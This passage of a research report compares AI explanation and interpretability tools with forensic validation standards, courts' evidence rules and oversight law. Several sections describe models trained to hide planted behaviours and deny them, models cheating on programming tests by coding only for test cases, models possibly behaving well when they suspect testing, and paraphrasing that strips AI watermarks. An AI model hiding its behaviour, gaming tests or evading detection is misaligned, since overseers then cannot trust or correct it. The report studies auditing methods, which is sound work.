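Participants valued the explanations even though these had barely helped them to spot mistakes. Kim and colleagues asked how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they would choose it instead. The average answer was 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds for fun, and 10.9 points for high-risk uses, such as self-driving cars. Participants were therefore willing to give up more accuracy for explanations when mistakes would be more harmful.

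### Whether the matches look alike to people

Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate how similar the matched patches looked. For ProtoTree, there was almost no correlation (0.06) between these ratings and the network's scores. For ProtoPNet, they found no statistically significant relationship, but the published p-values imply that this calculation used only about ten data points, too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

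Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticised the design of HIVE. HIVE tested only two prototype networks on one set of images, and it relied on graded ratings, which people use differently. It hid the similarity scores and grouped the prototypes by species, so participants did not see the evidence as the network combines it. It also showed ProtoPNet's usual rectangles, which can include parts of the picture that the network did not match.

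Davoodi and colleagues tried to fix these problems. They tested six prototype networks on birds, cars, and cats and dogs, and outlined the area each prototype had actually matched. Participants saw two matches at a time and said whether one, both or neither showed similar things. They judged 40% of ProtoPNet's matches similar, and the six networks ranged from 32% to 43%, with TesNet the highest. The researchers had chosen the prototypes that mattered most to each classification, so unimportant matches can't explain these low figures. The results therefore support HIVE's conclusion that people and prototype networks often differ in what they treat as similar.

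Another of their experiments seems to show the opposite, but it shows only that people can follow the last step of ProtoPNet's calculation, not that they can tell whether the answer is right, which is what HIVE tested. Participants saw a picture's ten strongest matches and guessed which class the network had chosen. For ProtoPNet, they were right 96% of the time. But each match came with a confidence percentage and a number standing for its class, so participants could have succeeded by comparing the percentages for each number, without looking at the patches. Davoodi and colleagues had also left out pictures for which the network would have given a different answer using only the ten strongest prototypes.

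*ProDG* (2026) reports more favourable evidence from a small user study. For everyday pictures, participants did better than chance at telling explanations based on the model's most likely classes from explanations based on random classes. This is an easy test, because a random class usually looks quite unlike the picture. An overseer is more likely to face a close non-match, such as one species of sparrow matched with another.

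*Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026) defends prototypes on psychological grounds, arguing that people naturally reason by similarity and that a real example from the training data can replace a user's misleading stereotype. But it also notes that users' trust depends on how well an explanation fits their existing ideas, which is a matter of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### Similar training examples and reliance

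The survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that explanations based on examples often made people more likely to act on an AI system's predictions instead of their own judgment, including when the predictions were incorrect. It also warns that user studies of explanations often give inconsistent results.

*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from a 2023 experiment by Valerie Chen and colleagues. Participants made predictions about people from either census-style data or short biographies. Some saw explanations that highlighted the most important details, and others saw the nearest neighbours, the training examples most similar to the case. Only the nearest neighbours improved participants' overall accuracy in either task.

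Both findings can be true. Suppose someone working alone gets 60% of cases right and the AI system gets 80% right. If seeing similar examples leads this person to follow the system every time, their accuracy rises to 80%, but they also accept all its mistakes. That may help someone who only wants more correct answers, but it would be useless for an overseer whose job is to catch the mistakes. A study of nearest-neighbour explanations therefore needs to report separately how often people accept correct predictions and how often they accept incorrect ones, as HIVE did for its four methods.

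### AI models in place of human participants

Kenny and colleagues tested whether AI models could stand in for the people in such studies. They adapted five published experiments on explanations and gave them to 14 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.8 Opus. They checked whether the models ranked the types of explanation in the same order as people did, without expecting the scores themselves to match. They measured agreement with a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

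The average correlation across the five experiments was 0.65. In the reliance experiment with census data, people were most accurate with nearest neighbours, less accurate in the control condition and least accurate with highlighted details. All 14 models' rankings correlated positively with this ranking, but only four matched it exactly. With three conditions, swapping two adjacent ones lowers the correlation to 0.5, and a random ranking scores at least 0.5 half the time. For six of the models, the range of uncertainty around the correlation included negative values.

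On the biographies task, the models were so accurate without explanations that adding them could improve their answers very little, so Kenny and colleagues left the task out of their main results. As models become more capable, they may become worse substitutes for people who need help. Kenny and colleagues recommend using models alongside tests with people, not in place of those tests.

Even if AI stand-ins correctly predicted that people do better with nearest neighbours than with heatmaps, researchers would still not know whether people accept 10% or 60% of wrong predictions, which is the number an overseer needs most. Replacing people with AI stand-ins may also save little. Kim and colleagues paid about $70 for one of their 50-person studies and say that the main burden is the time and expertise needed to design the study, which AI stand-ins would not remove.

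### How an internal feature gets its label

AI models can also be the real readers of an explanation, when developers use them to audit other models. An auditor who wants to look inside a language model often uses a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a short list of active features, drawn from a dictionary of between 100,000 and 10 million. People can't inspect so many, as *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) points out, so a language model usually writes the labels:

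1. Software runs many texts through the model and collects those that activate the feature most strongly.
2. A language model reads these texts and describes what they have in common. In one version, described in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), it reads ten documents that activate the feature and ten that don't.
3. To score the label, a language model uses it to predict where the feature will be active in other texts, and software compares the predictions with the feature's actual activity.

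*DECODE* (2026) gives the example of a feature that responds to "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", which would get a label such as "mathematics". Another feature responds to "freind", "adress" and "recieve", and would get a label about typing errors.

A feature label is a claim about similarity. The label "mathematics" beside a passage means only that the passage activated the same feature as texts that a language model described as having mathematics in common. It doesn't show that the feature affected the output of the model being explained.

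A feature's label can be wrong even as a description of what activates the feature. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) found eight features whose labels scored above 0.9 but which did not activate on any new text written to fit the label. For three of them, the way the new texts began may have been the cause. *DECODE* describes features that seem to track a concept but have arbitrary exceptions, where a different feature activates instead.

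An accurate label can also fit many features. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* argues that an adequate description of a feature may therefore fail to identify it. Hair examiners faced the same limit. The paper also cites research in which labels scored about as well for a model with random parameters as for a trained one. Hanawa and colleagues treated that kind of result as a failure in their tests of relevance metrics. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) notes that some interpretability researchers regard automatically written labels only as hypotheses.

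### Evidence from the wrong case

Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, tested whether an AI auditor treats such labels with suitable caution. The auditor had to read 60 passages from AI laws and policies, identify the important issues in each, such as who has which obligation, and cite evidence for its findings. It wrote ten reports on each passage, each with a different package of evidence, or 600 in all.

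One package contained only the passage. Another added surface evidence (key sentences that software had picked out from the passage). Five packages each added the output of a single tool for reading a second language model's internal activity as it processed the passage. Sparse autoencoder labels were among these outputs. A combined package contained several kinds of internal evidence, and a hybrid package added the surface evidence to the combined one. The last package, a shuffled control, looked like the combined package but, without the auditor's knowledge, took its internal evidence from a different case.

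The auditor cited an average of 10.13 pieces of evidence per report with the combined package and 9.65 with the shuffled package. It cited 93.2% of the available sparse autoencoder labels when they came from the right case and 95.9% when they came from the wrong one. A citation by this auditor was therefore no evidence that the label was relevant.

Reviewers scored the reports from four of the packages on a scale of 1 to 5. For misuse of evidence, a higher score is worse.

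| Evidence added to the passage | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Combined internal | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Hybrid | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Shuffled internal | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Of the 60 shuffled reports, 39 scored at least 4 for correctness even though all 60 received the worst possible score for misuse. Only 3 of the 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak. One passage, from Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms, dealt with confidentiality and complaints. Its shuffled report was partly right about the passage but cited internal evidence about transparency that belonged to another case.

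The auditor could answer correctly because it still had the passage. A reviewer who checked only the conclusions would have approved many of these reports, including their irrelevant evidence. That would do little harm when the passage settles the question. But in an audit for hidden behaviour, the internal evidence may be all the auditor has, and it could write a confident report even if that evidence is irrelevant.

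Both models in the experiment were small by current standards. The auditor, Qwen 2.5 7B, has 7 billion parameters, and Gemma 2 2B, the source of the internal evidence, has about 2 billion. A stronger auditor might have detected that the evidence didn't fit. Yoo also did not test whether human auditors would be fooled. The hybrid package did best for usefulness, but it contained about 23 pieces of evidence on average, compared with about 3 in the surface package, so its advantage may have come from the amount of evidence rather than the mixture.

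### Finding planted behaviours

Policy passages are a poor test of whether internal evidence can help, because the auditor hardly needs it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) set a task where it might matter more. They trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and not to admit to it.

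An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each model and each set of tools.

Two of the tools rely on similarity. Sparse autoencoders gave the investigator labelled features. The logit lens takes the dot product of the model's internal state with a stored vector for each word and lists the closest words. Neither helped much on any type of model. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the most successful tool. That tool used another AI model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, and it used no information from inside the target.

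Feature labels did help with one of the models that had learned to be sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs without extra tools and in 8 of 16 with the sparse autoencoder. The labels mentioned AI governance and criticism of government, so the investigator followed that lead and confirmed the bias by questioning the model about AI policy. Other tools provided better leads for the same model, with success in up to 15 of 16 runs.

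An investigator can miss a behavior even when given a relevant label. Another group of models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder produced a closely related label, about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where a tool surfaces good evidence that the investigator fails to use. A more capable investigator might narrow the gap.

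*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested similar tools on 720 small models with planted decision rules. Each model received ten facts about a case, such as a car's colour and year, and answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether to buy the car. Its hidden rule used only one to four of those facts. An AI agent saw ten of the model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's decisions on other cases. The table shows the results for models that had not learned to explain their decisions.

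| Information given to the agent | Decisions predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% |
| Plus cosine similarity between internal states and input words | 74.6% |
| Plus logit lens | 74.6% |
| Plus sparse autoencoder labels | 74.9% |
| Plus gradients | 77.9% |
| Plus relevance patching, a refined gradient method | 79.7% |

For comparison, Zhong and colleagues copied the model's decision on the most similar of the ten known cases. This was right only 65.1% of the time, because two cases can agree on most facts and still differ on the one that determines the decision.

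To see why the tools differed, they also calculated how strongly each tool's output pointed to each fact in each model, then checked what explained the variation. For the logit lens, the identity of the fact explained 47% of the variation, and whether the hidden rule used that fact explained only about 2%. For relevance patching, the figures were 3% and 56%. The logit lens therefore mostly reflected what the case was about, while relevance patching reflected what drove the decision. Sparse autoencoder scores were no better than chance at picking out the facts in the rule.

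The planted rules were artificial, and the models had only about 2 billion parameters. But the similarity-based tools failed in an unusually simple setting, where each fact was clearly named, which is a bad sign for harder audits.

### Predicting what would change the answer

An explanation that identifies the real cause of a behaviour should help someone predict what would change it. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to test explanations of behaviours that nobody had planted. The researchers collected surprising responses from language models, mostly to real users' prompts, and had an AI agent edit each prompt to see which edits changed the behaviour.

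Gemma 3 27B misread a short function whose parameters were named "max" and "min". The function returned whole numbers from 2 to 11, but in 26 of 30 attempts the model gave the wrong range, typically 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the original names had evidently misled it.

Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into a test. A predictor, another AI model, read the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurred. In some versions, it could also use one of three tools for reading the original model's internal activity: labelled sparse autoencoder features, an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about internal activity) or a natural-language autoencoder (a model trained to describe that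 activity in words). The scores below give the chance that the predictor rated an edit that mattered above one that didn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With feature labels | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.809 | 0.810 | 0.812 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.746 | 0.784 | 0.654 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.812 | 0.810 | 0.808 |

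No tool helped any of the predictors, and two tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The tools also didn't help in tests on a second target model or in tests that gave the predictors more access to them. These predictors were far more capable than Yoo's auditor, so a weak auditor can't be the whole explanation.

The tools usually described both the behaviour and the edited part of the prompt, but not the connection between them. Karvonen and colleagues examined the natural-language autoencoder's output for 479 edits that changed the behaviour, and found an explicit statement of the cause for only 3. Vaguer supporting clues appeared for 47% of the edits that changed the behaviour and 30% of those that didn't, a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. These clues mostly repeated what the predictor could already see in the conversation.

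A plausible description could also mislead. In one case, a user asked about goals set by streamers on the video site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool described in the prompt, and changing that setting stopped the behaviour. But the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had chosen a well-known name. Without the descriptions, the predictor had leaned towards the right answer.

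One defence of such tools is that auditors should use them to generate hypotheses, as the investigator did with the model that opposed AI regulation. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that this adds much when the auditor already has a specific behaviour to explain. They took four published cases in which researchers had used a natural-language autoencoder to find the cause of a behaviour, and gave older Claude models only a description of the behaviour. In every case, the models named the published cause among their first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The tools may be more useful for searching many conversations for behaviours that nobody has noticed.

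The test covers only causes that lie in the prompt, which could bias the results for or against the tools. The predictor can already see these causes, so a tool may have little to add. An auditor who suspects such a cause can also edit the prompt and run the model again. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a complete investigation at about $1 to $2 in fees for the investigating model. But no simple edit can show whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested, if it didn't say so in its output. Auditors have the most reason to consult internal features in such cases, but these are also the cases where they are least able to check whether the labels have misled them.

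## Validation standards for forensic methods, and how well compliance works

An overseer usually can't tell from a single match whether the method behind it works, so someone has to determine that in advance. In the United States, judges decide whether a jury may hear forensic evidence, and accrediting bodies and standards committees decide how laboratories must check their methods. No equivalent authority exists yet for AI explanations.

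### What a judge has to decide

For much of the twentieth century, American courts mainly asked whether specialists in the relevant field accepted a method. Hair comparison could pass that test easily, because the specialists were hair examiners. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a morning-sickness drug had caused birth defects, the US Supreme Court gave federal judges a longer list of factors:

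- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so
- whether researchers have published it and submitted it to peer review
- its known or potential error rate
- whether standards control how people use it
- whether the relevant field generally accepts it

Judges may weigh these factors as they see fit, and the court set no maximum error rate. In 1999 it extended the judge's duty to experts who rely on skill or experience, so calling firearms examination a craft does not exempt it.

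Federal Rule of Evidence 702 sets the formal requirements for expert testimony, which must help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. The last two requirements are close to what PCAST calls foundational validity and validity as applied.

Many judges nevertheless let doubtful experts testify and left the jury to decide how much weight to give their testimony. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives this as a reason for the amendment that took effect in December 2023. The rule now states that the party offering the expert must show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets all four requirements.

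In a note on the amendment, the committee that drafted it advised forensic experts not to claim complete certainty when their method is subjective. It advised judges to obtain an estimate of the method's error rate "where possible", and to limit testimony about matching features to what the method can reliably support. This is sound advice, but a judge can still admit a method whose error rate nobody has measured. Even a judge who asks for an error rate may not get a clear answer, because the rate for firearms examiners depends heavily on how researchers count inconclusive results.

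### Limiting testimony instead of excluding it

Because of this uncertainty, judges have often let firearms examiners testify but restricted what they may say. Maryland's highest court did this in *Abruquah v. State* (2023). An examiner had told a jury that bullets from a murder scene came from Kobina Abruquah's revolver, and the jury convicted him. The court ruled, by four votes to three, that the research could support a statement that the marks were consistent or inconsistent with that gun, but not an unqualified statement that the gun had fired the bullets. The majority was troubled by how the studies treated inconclusive results, and by how often examiners changed their answers when they saw the same items again. It ordered a new trial. The dissenters thought the trial judge had been entitled to admit the original testimony.

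The ruling stops examiners from overstating a match, but jurors still don't learn how strong the match is. Some permitted wording is so weak that it discards most of the evidence. In *United States v. Tibbs* (2019), a judge in Washington, D.C. allowed an examiner to say only that the gun could not be excluded as the source. In the cartridge-case test by Monson and colleagues, examiners failed to exclude the gun for 98% of the matching pairs and just over 51% of the non-matching ones. Taken literally, "cannot be excluded" has a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, whereas an identification in the same test had a ratio of 92. A juror who hears that phrase can't tell whether the examiner saw a strong correspondence or could not decide. Jurors would learn more if the examiner could report an identification and how often examiners in the studies got such pairs wrong.

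### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to AI output when an expert witness relies on it. It does not clearly apply when a party submits the output directly, or through someone who only ran the program. Furman gives the example of a program that determines how similar two works of art are. If an art historian testified to the same similarity, the judge would have to examine the historian's method.

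A memo prepared for the May 2026 meeting of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) describes some recent cases. In one, a woman mailed herself an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, and followed it to the home of a man accused of embezzling mail. She could not explain how the device worked, but an appeals court accepted her testimony under the low standard for showing that evidence is authentic. In another, St. Louis police arrested and jailed a man largely because of a mistaken facial recognition match. The database consisted mostly of people of colour who had received traffic tickets, and nobody had trained the officers to use the software. That case was a civil suit against the police, so it didn't decide whether the match would have been admissible at trial, but it shows what can happen when untrained users rely on a facial recognition match.

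Courts have done better when an expert testified. In a New York dispute over a trust, an expert had checked his damages calculation with Microsoft's chatbot Copilot but could not recall what he had asked it. The court repeatedly entered a prompt of its own into Copilot and got a different value each time. The court found no evidence that the tool was reliable.

The committee tried to close the gap with a new Rule 707, which it published for comment on August 15, 2025. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* reproduces the text. The draft required "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert to meet the requirements of Rule 702 if that rule would have covered the same evidence from a witness. It exempted simple scientific instruments.

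The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) urged the committee to reject the rule. It pointed out that the term includes technologies that are not AI, and thought the wording would probably encourage parties to introduce unreliable evidence. A few commenters saw no problem to solve yet. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, replied that parties were already offering AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

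Some commenters said AI evidence should always need an expert to vouch for it, while others argued that unbiased validation tests could establish reliability without one. The committee's redraft ordinarily requires an expert but lets the judge accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. It applies only to "artificial intelligence" and requires advance notice to the other side.

The note to this redraft is the part most relevant to AI matches. Under it, judges should consider whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances, and whether independent evaluators have had access to it. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that its reliability has not been shown. The party offering the result can overcome this with validation studies showing a low error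 rate, which is the same logic as a black-box study. But the redraft doesn't require anyone to test an explanation when there is one. A party could show a bird's wing beside a training image of a similar wing without being specifically required to prove that the wing had affected the label.

On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to advance the redraft and to consult technology experts first. *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, by the law firm Proskauer, reports that the Standing Committee, which oversees the committee, also took no action on June 3–4 and returned the rule for further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was then more than three years from taking effect.

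The committee met again in Boston on October 15. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a panel there on deepfakes, a separate problem that the committee addresses in another draft rule. The prospects for Rule 707 have not improved since, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the AI project.

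The law professor Jeffrey Bellin has proposed a different solution, extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) explains that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty, although the hearsay rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them. Under Bellin's proposal, the existing hearsay exceptions would help judges decide which AI statements to admit. The committee had doubted that hearsay law was suitable, since its usual remedy is to cross-examine the speaker, which is impossible with an AI process. The proposal would deal well with the police officer's testimony, but it is less obvious that it would produce an error rate for a tool that compares fingerprints or paintings.

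### Accreditation and laboratory standards

Accreditation means that an outside body has assessed a laboratory against a published standard, usually ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. The assessors check, among other things, that the laboratory has validated its methods, keeps proper records and employs competent staff. They do not normally repeat the validation.

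A newer series, ISO 21043, applies specifically to forensic science. Its five parts cover vocabulary, the recovery of items from a scene, analysis, interpretation and reporting. The last three were published in 2025. The interpretation part follows the reasoning behind likelihood ratios. The series standardises the process but does not set a maximum error rate for any kind of match.

An accredited laboratory can therefore follow a poor method faithfully. The Texas Forensic Science Commission accredits crime laboratories and licenses analysts in the state. It distinguishes between a method's performance, which is how well it separates true matches from non-matches, and an analyst's conformance, which is whether the analyst followed the procedure. The FBI's hair examiners may have followed their procedure perfectly even in the nine cases where DNA later contradicted them.

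The commission's best-known inquiry examined the performance of a method, bitemark comparison. It followed a complaint about the murder conviction of Steven Chaney. At his trial, a dentist had put the chance that someone else made the mark at one in a million. In 2016 the commission recommended that Texas courts stop admitting bitemark comparisons until research had validated them. Even a careful dentist had no validated method to follow, so disciplining a careless one would not have solved the problem.

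The distinction also helps in interpreting inconclusive answers. If a laboratory forbids eliminations based on individual marks, an examiner who answers "inconclusive" for two obviously different bullets has conformed to the procedure, but the procedure has performed badly.

Conformance is easier to check for an AI match, at least for the calculation, because an engineer can confirm that the software used the right model version and formula. But perfect conformance shows only that the tool worked as its developers intended, and they might have intended it to compare pictures by their compression traces.

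### Audits of DNA software

Probabilistic genotyping software shows how far a formal standard can fall short of its purpose. Laboratories use it on mixtures of several people's DNA to compute a likelihood ratio for whether a particular person contributed. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, reported in 2025 that 91 American laboratories used it and that it had been used in more than 690,000 cases worldwide.

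A laboratory must test the software on its own premises before using it in casework. In 2020 the standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published ASB 018, which sets requirements for these tests. One purpose of the tests is to establish the range of samples for which the software is reliable. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) compares the standard's aims with five published STRmix validation reports. It concludes that all five could count as compliant but fell short of what the standard was meant to achieve.

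One problem was that some audits tested the software without its users. An analyst has to tell the program how many people contributed to a sample, and a wrong number can greatly change the result. Two of the audits supplied the true number, which nobody knows in a real case. New York City's laboratory used analysts' own estimates in its audit, and these were too low for 25 of 40 five-person mixtures. Some of these mixtures then produced false negatives. The laboratory also claimed that a trained analyst would notice and correct certain odd results, but it did not test this.

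Only two of the five audits deliberately created the hardest samples, which are mixtures of DNA from relatives. Relatives share much of their DNA, so these mixtures are more likely to produce a false positive. Laboratories often encounter such close non-matches. In Colorado, the software's developer appears to have carried out at least part of the audit, so even the human decisions in it may not have been made by the laboratory's staff.

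The standard's wording made much of this possible. It requires laboratories to "address" or "consider" various matters, which they can do with little or no testing. It requires samples that represent the laboratory's intended casework but does not require the laboratory to state what that casework is, so an outsider can't check whether the samples were representative. Most seriously, the auditors did not treat the errors they observed as failures or use them to set limits on the software.

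Jin and colleagues cite two federal cases in which judges excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the laboratory's validated range, and a third in which the judge admitted some results and excluded others. In another case, the court counted compliance with published standards, including the academy's, in favour of admitting the evidence. A laboratory that meets the standard without setting firm limits can therefore cite its compliance to support admission, and the defence has less to object to.

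Jin and colleagues interpreted the requirements as permissively as they could to find out what the standard would allow, so a strict assessor might have failed some of these audits. Three of the five audits predate the standard, and only one claims to comply with it. The five reports are also a small share of the roughly 100 that probably exist, and two members of the team often testify as experts in cases involving such software. The study therefore doesn't show how common bad audits are, but it does show that a claim of compliance with ASB 018 isn't enough to tell a good audit from a bad one.

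### AI watermarks as evidence

Some AI developers embed a signal, called a watermark, in generated text so that software can recognise it later. One method, KGW, uses each word or piece of a word to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, then makes the model favour green words for the next position. A detector looks for an unusually high proportion of green words. A related method, Unigram, keeps the same green list throughout, while Google's SynthID-Text uses a more complicated scoring scheme. A positive result is a kind of match between the text and the pattern the watermark should leave.

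*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026) tested whether watermark matches would meet the Daubert factors. Tamim and Khan generated 30 texts with each watermarking method and checked how many the detector found. They also had a small language model paraphrase the texts, as someone trying to hide their origin might do.

| Method | Watermarked texts missed (95% interval) | Controls wrongly flagged | Paraphrases that removed a detected watermark |
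|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 21 of 30, or 70% (52.1–83.3%) | 0 of 237 | 100 of 100 |
| Unigram | 25 of 30, or 83% (66.4–92.7%) | 0 of 237 | 41 of 41 |
| SynthID-Text | 24 of 30, or 80% (62.7–90.5%) | 10 of 184, or 5.4% | 58 of 59 |

For SynthID-Text, a positive result was only about 3.7 times as likely for a watermarked text as for a control, which was a paraphrase of human writing. That would be very weak evidence against, for example, a student accused of cheating. With KGW and Unigram, a positive result would be much stronger evidence of a watermark, but a negative result would be only weak evidence that a text had none.

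The 80% false negative rate for SynthID-Text counts "uncertain" results as errors, and firearms researchers disagree about whether to count such results that way. The detector returned "uncertain" for 80% of the watermarked texts and detected the other 20%, so it apparently never classified a watermarked text as unmarked. Excluding the uncertain results would reduce the false negative rate to zero.

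The test was also small. The 100 KGW paraphrases came from at most nine texts, because the detector had found only nine to begin with, so they provide less information than 100 separate texts would. Tamim and Khan used the open-source version of SynthID-Text, not the system Google runs. SynthID-Text detected 20% of unaltered watermarked texts in their test, compared with 99.8% in earlier research they cite. Both figures may be correct for their own models and settings, in which case neither gives a general error rate for the method.

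Tamim and Khan tried to turn the legal criteria into a scorecard. Each method could earn up to 60 points and also had to pass three tests. One test required its error rates to be documented, but nothing in the scorecard required them to be low. Unigram scored 40 and passed all three tests, so it was rated "conditionally forensic ready", even though it had missed 83% of watermarked texts and failed to detect any that had been paraphrased. Tamim and Khan acknowledge that points alone can't identify a useless method.

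### Laws on human oversight of AI

The most prominent legal duty to make AI systems overseeable is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly and override it. The article mentions taking into account the interpretation tools and methods available, but it does not require anyone to show that those tools give faithful explanations.

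Other articles come close to filling this gap but don't. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which developers must state in the system's instructions. But a classifier that labels 95% of pictures correctly could meet such a requirement even if the training examples it displayed had nothing to do with its labels. Article 86 gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of certain decisions, but it doesn't require anyone to test whether the explanation is true.

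As originally passed, the Act applied these duties to the high-risk uses it lists, such as hiring and policing, from August 2026, and to AI built into regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the supporting technical standards were not ready. It proposed final deadlines of December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for products.

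American lending rules come closer to requiring faithfulness. A lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the main reasons, and these must accurately describe the factors it considered. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau advised that lenders who use software to explain complex models must be able to validate the accuracy of the explanations, and warned that this may be impossible for some models. But the guidance was about reasons given to applicants, and it did not specify a test or an acceptable error rate.

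Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, if a high-risk system has identified someone remotely, for example by comparing a face on a camera with a database. The law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate. The Act does not require the second person to be unaware of the first one's verdict, or either person to judge the faces before seeing the system's score. Three FBI examiners and an outside expert all confirmed the match to Brandon Mayfield, so requiring only that a certain number of people agree would not have protected him.

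## What a validation study of AI matches would need

No law or standard yet sets out how developers should test an AI match, but most of the design can come from forensic science. PCAST set six criteria for a study meant to establish that a forensic method works. The study needs enough examiners and representative samples, answers hidden from the examiners and everyone they deal with, a design and analysis fixed in advance, organisers with no stake in the outcome, open data and software, and similar results from separate research groups. The design proposed here also includes explanations taken from the wrong case, comparisons between overseers with and without an explanation, and different standards of proof for different uses. These additions are not in PCAST's list and are proposals that adapt forensic practice to AI.

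### The claim and the cases

Suppose a company wants to validate its tool for identifying which of a model's answers were caused by a batch of bad medical documents. For each answer the tool identifies, the company could test the claim that the model would give that answer less than half as often if the batch had been left out of training. Researchers can check this by retraining the model without the batch. The supposed cause is the whole batch, not any one document. This claim is more useful to test than the claim that the documents resemble the answer, which nobody doubts.

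Researchers should choose the cut-off before they see any results. Karvonen and colleagues counted a prompt edit as affecting a behaviour if it changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if the change was at most 15 points. Leaving out the edits in between gave them clear answers but removed some of the hardest cases. A validation study should keep these cases and report them separately.

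The test cases should come from the population of cases in which people will use the method. Cuellar and colleagues want firearms researchers to identify the full range of guns, ammunition and examiners involved in real cases, then take a random or systematic sample. An AI developer can do this more easily by sampling from its own record of users' questions, if privacy rules allow. It can then describe the population precisely, for example as questions about medicines put to one version of the model, with a search of 5 million documents.

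The sample also needs enough hard cases. PCAST reports that the president of the leading American supplier of forensic proficiency tests has said that "Easy tests are favored by the community". Companies that sell explanation tools would also have an incentive to favor easy tests.

### Planting the answers

A validation study needs trials whose correct answers the researchers already know, because errors in ordinary use can go unnoticed. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified to an error rate of one in 11 million cases, because the unit had made about 11 million identifications in 11 years and only one mistake had come to light. A developer who estimated a tool's error rate from users' complaints would also be counting only the errors that people noticed.

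To create them, researchers could train several models with the bad batch, then train a second version of each with the batch replaced by the same number of harmless documents. They could then make five kinds of trial.

| Kind of trial | How researchers make it | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| True match | Pair an answer with the batch that taught it, after retraining confirms the link | Match |
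| Close non-match | Pair an answer with documents on the same subject and in the same style that the model never saw | Non-match |
| Missing source | Remove the true source from the collection before the tool searches it | Non-match |
| Wrong case | Show the explanation that the tool produced for an unrelated answer | Non-match |
| Twin model | Use an answer from the model trained without the batch | Non-match |

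The FBI fingerprint study searched a database for close non-matches, so including them is established practice. Karvonen and colleagues found an easy way to get something similar from natural behaviour. Each of their false claims named a cause that a capable AI investigator had considered promising enough to test, but that turned out to make little difference.

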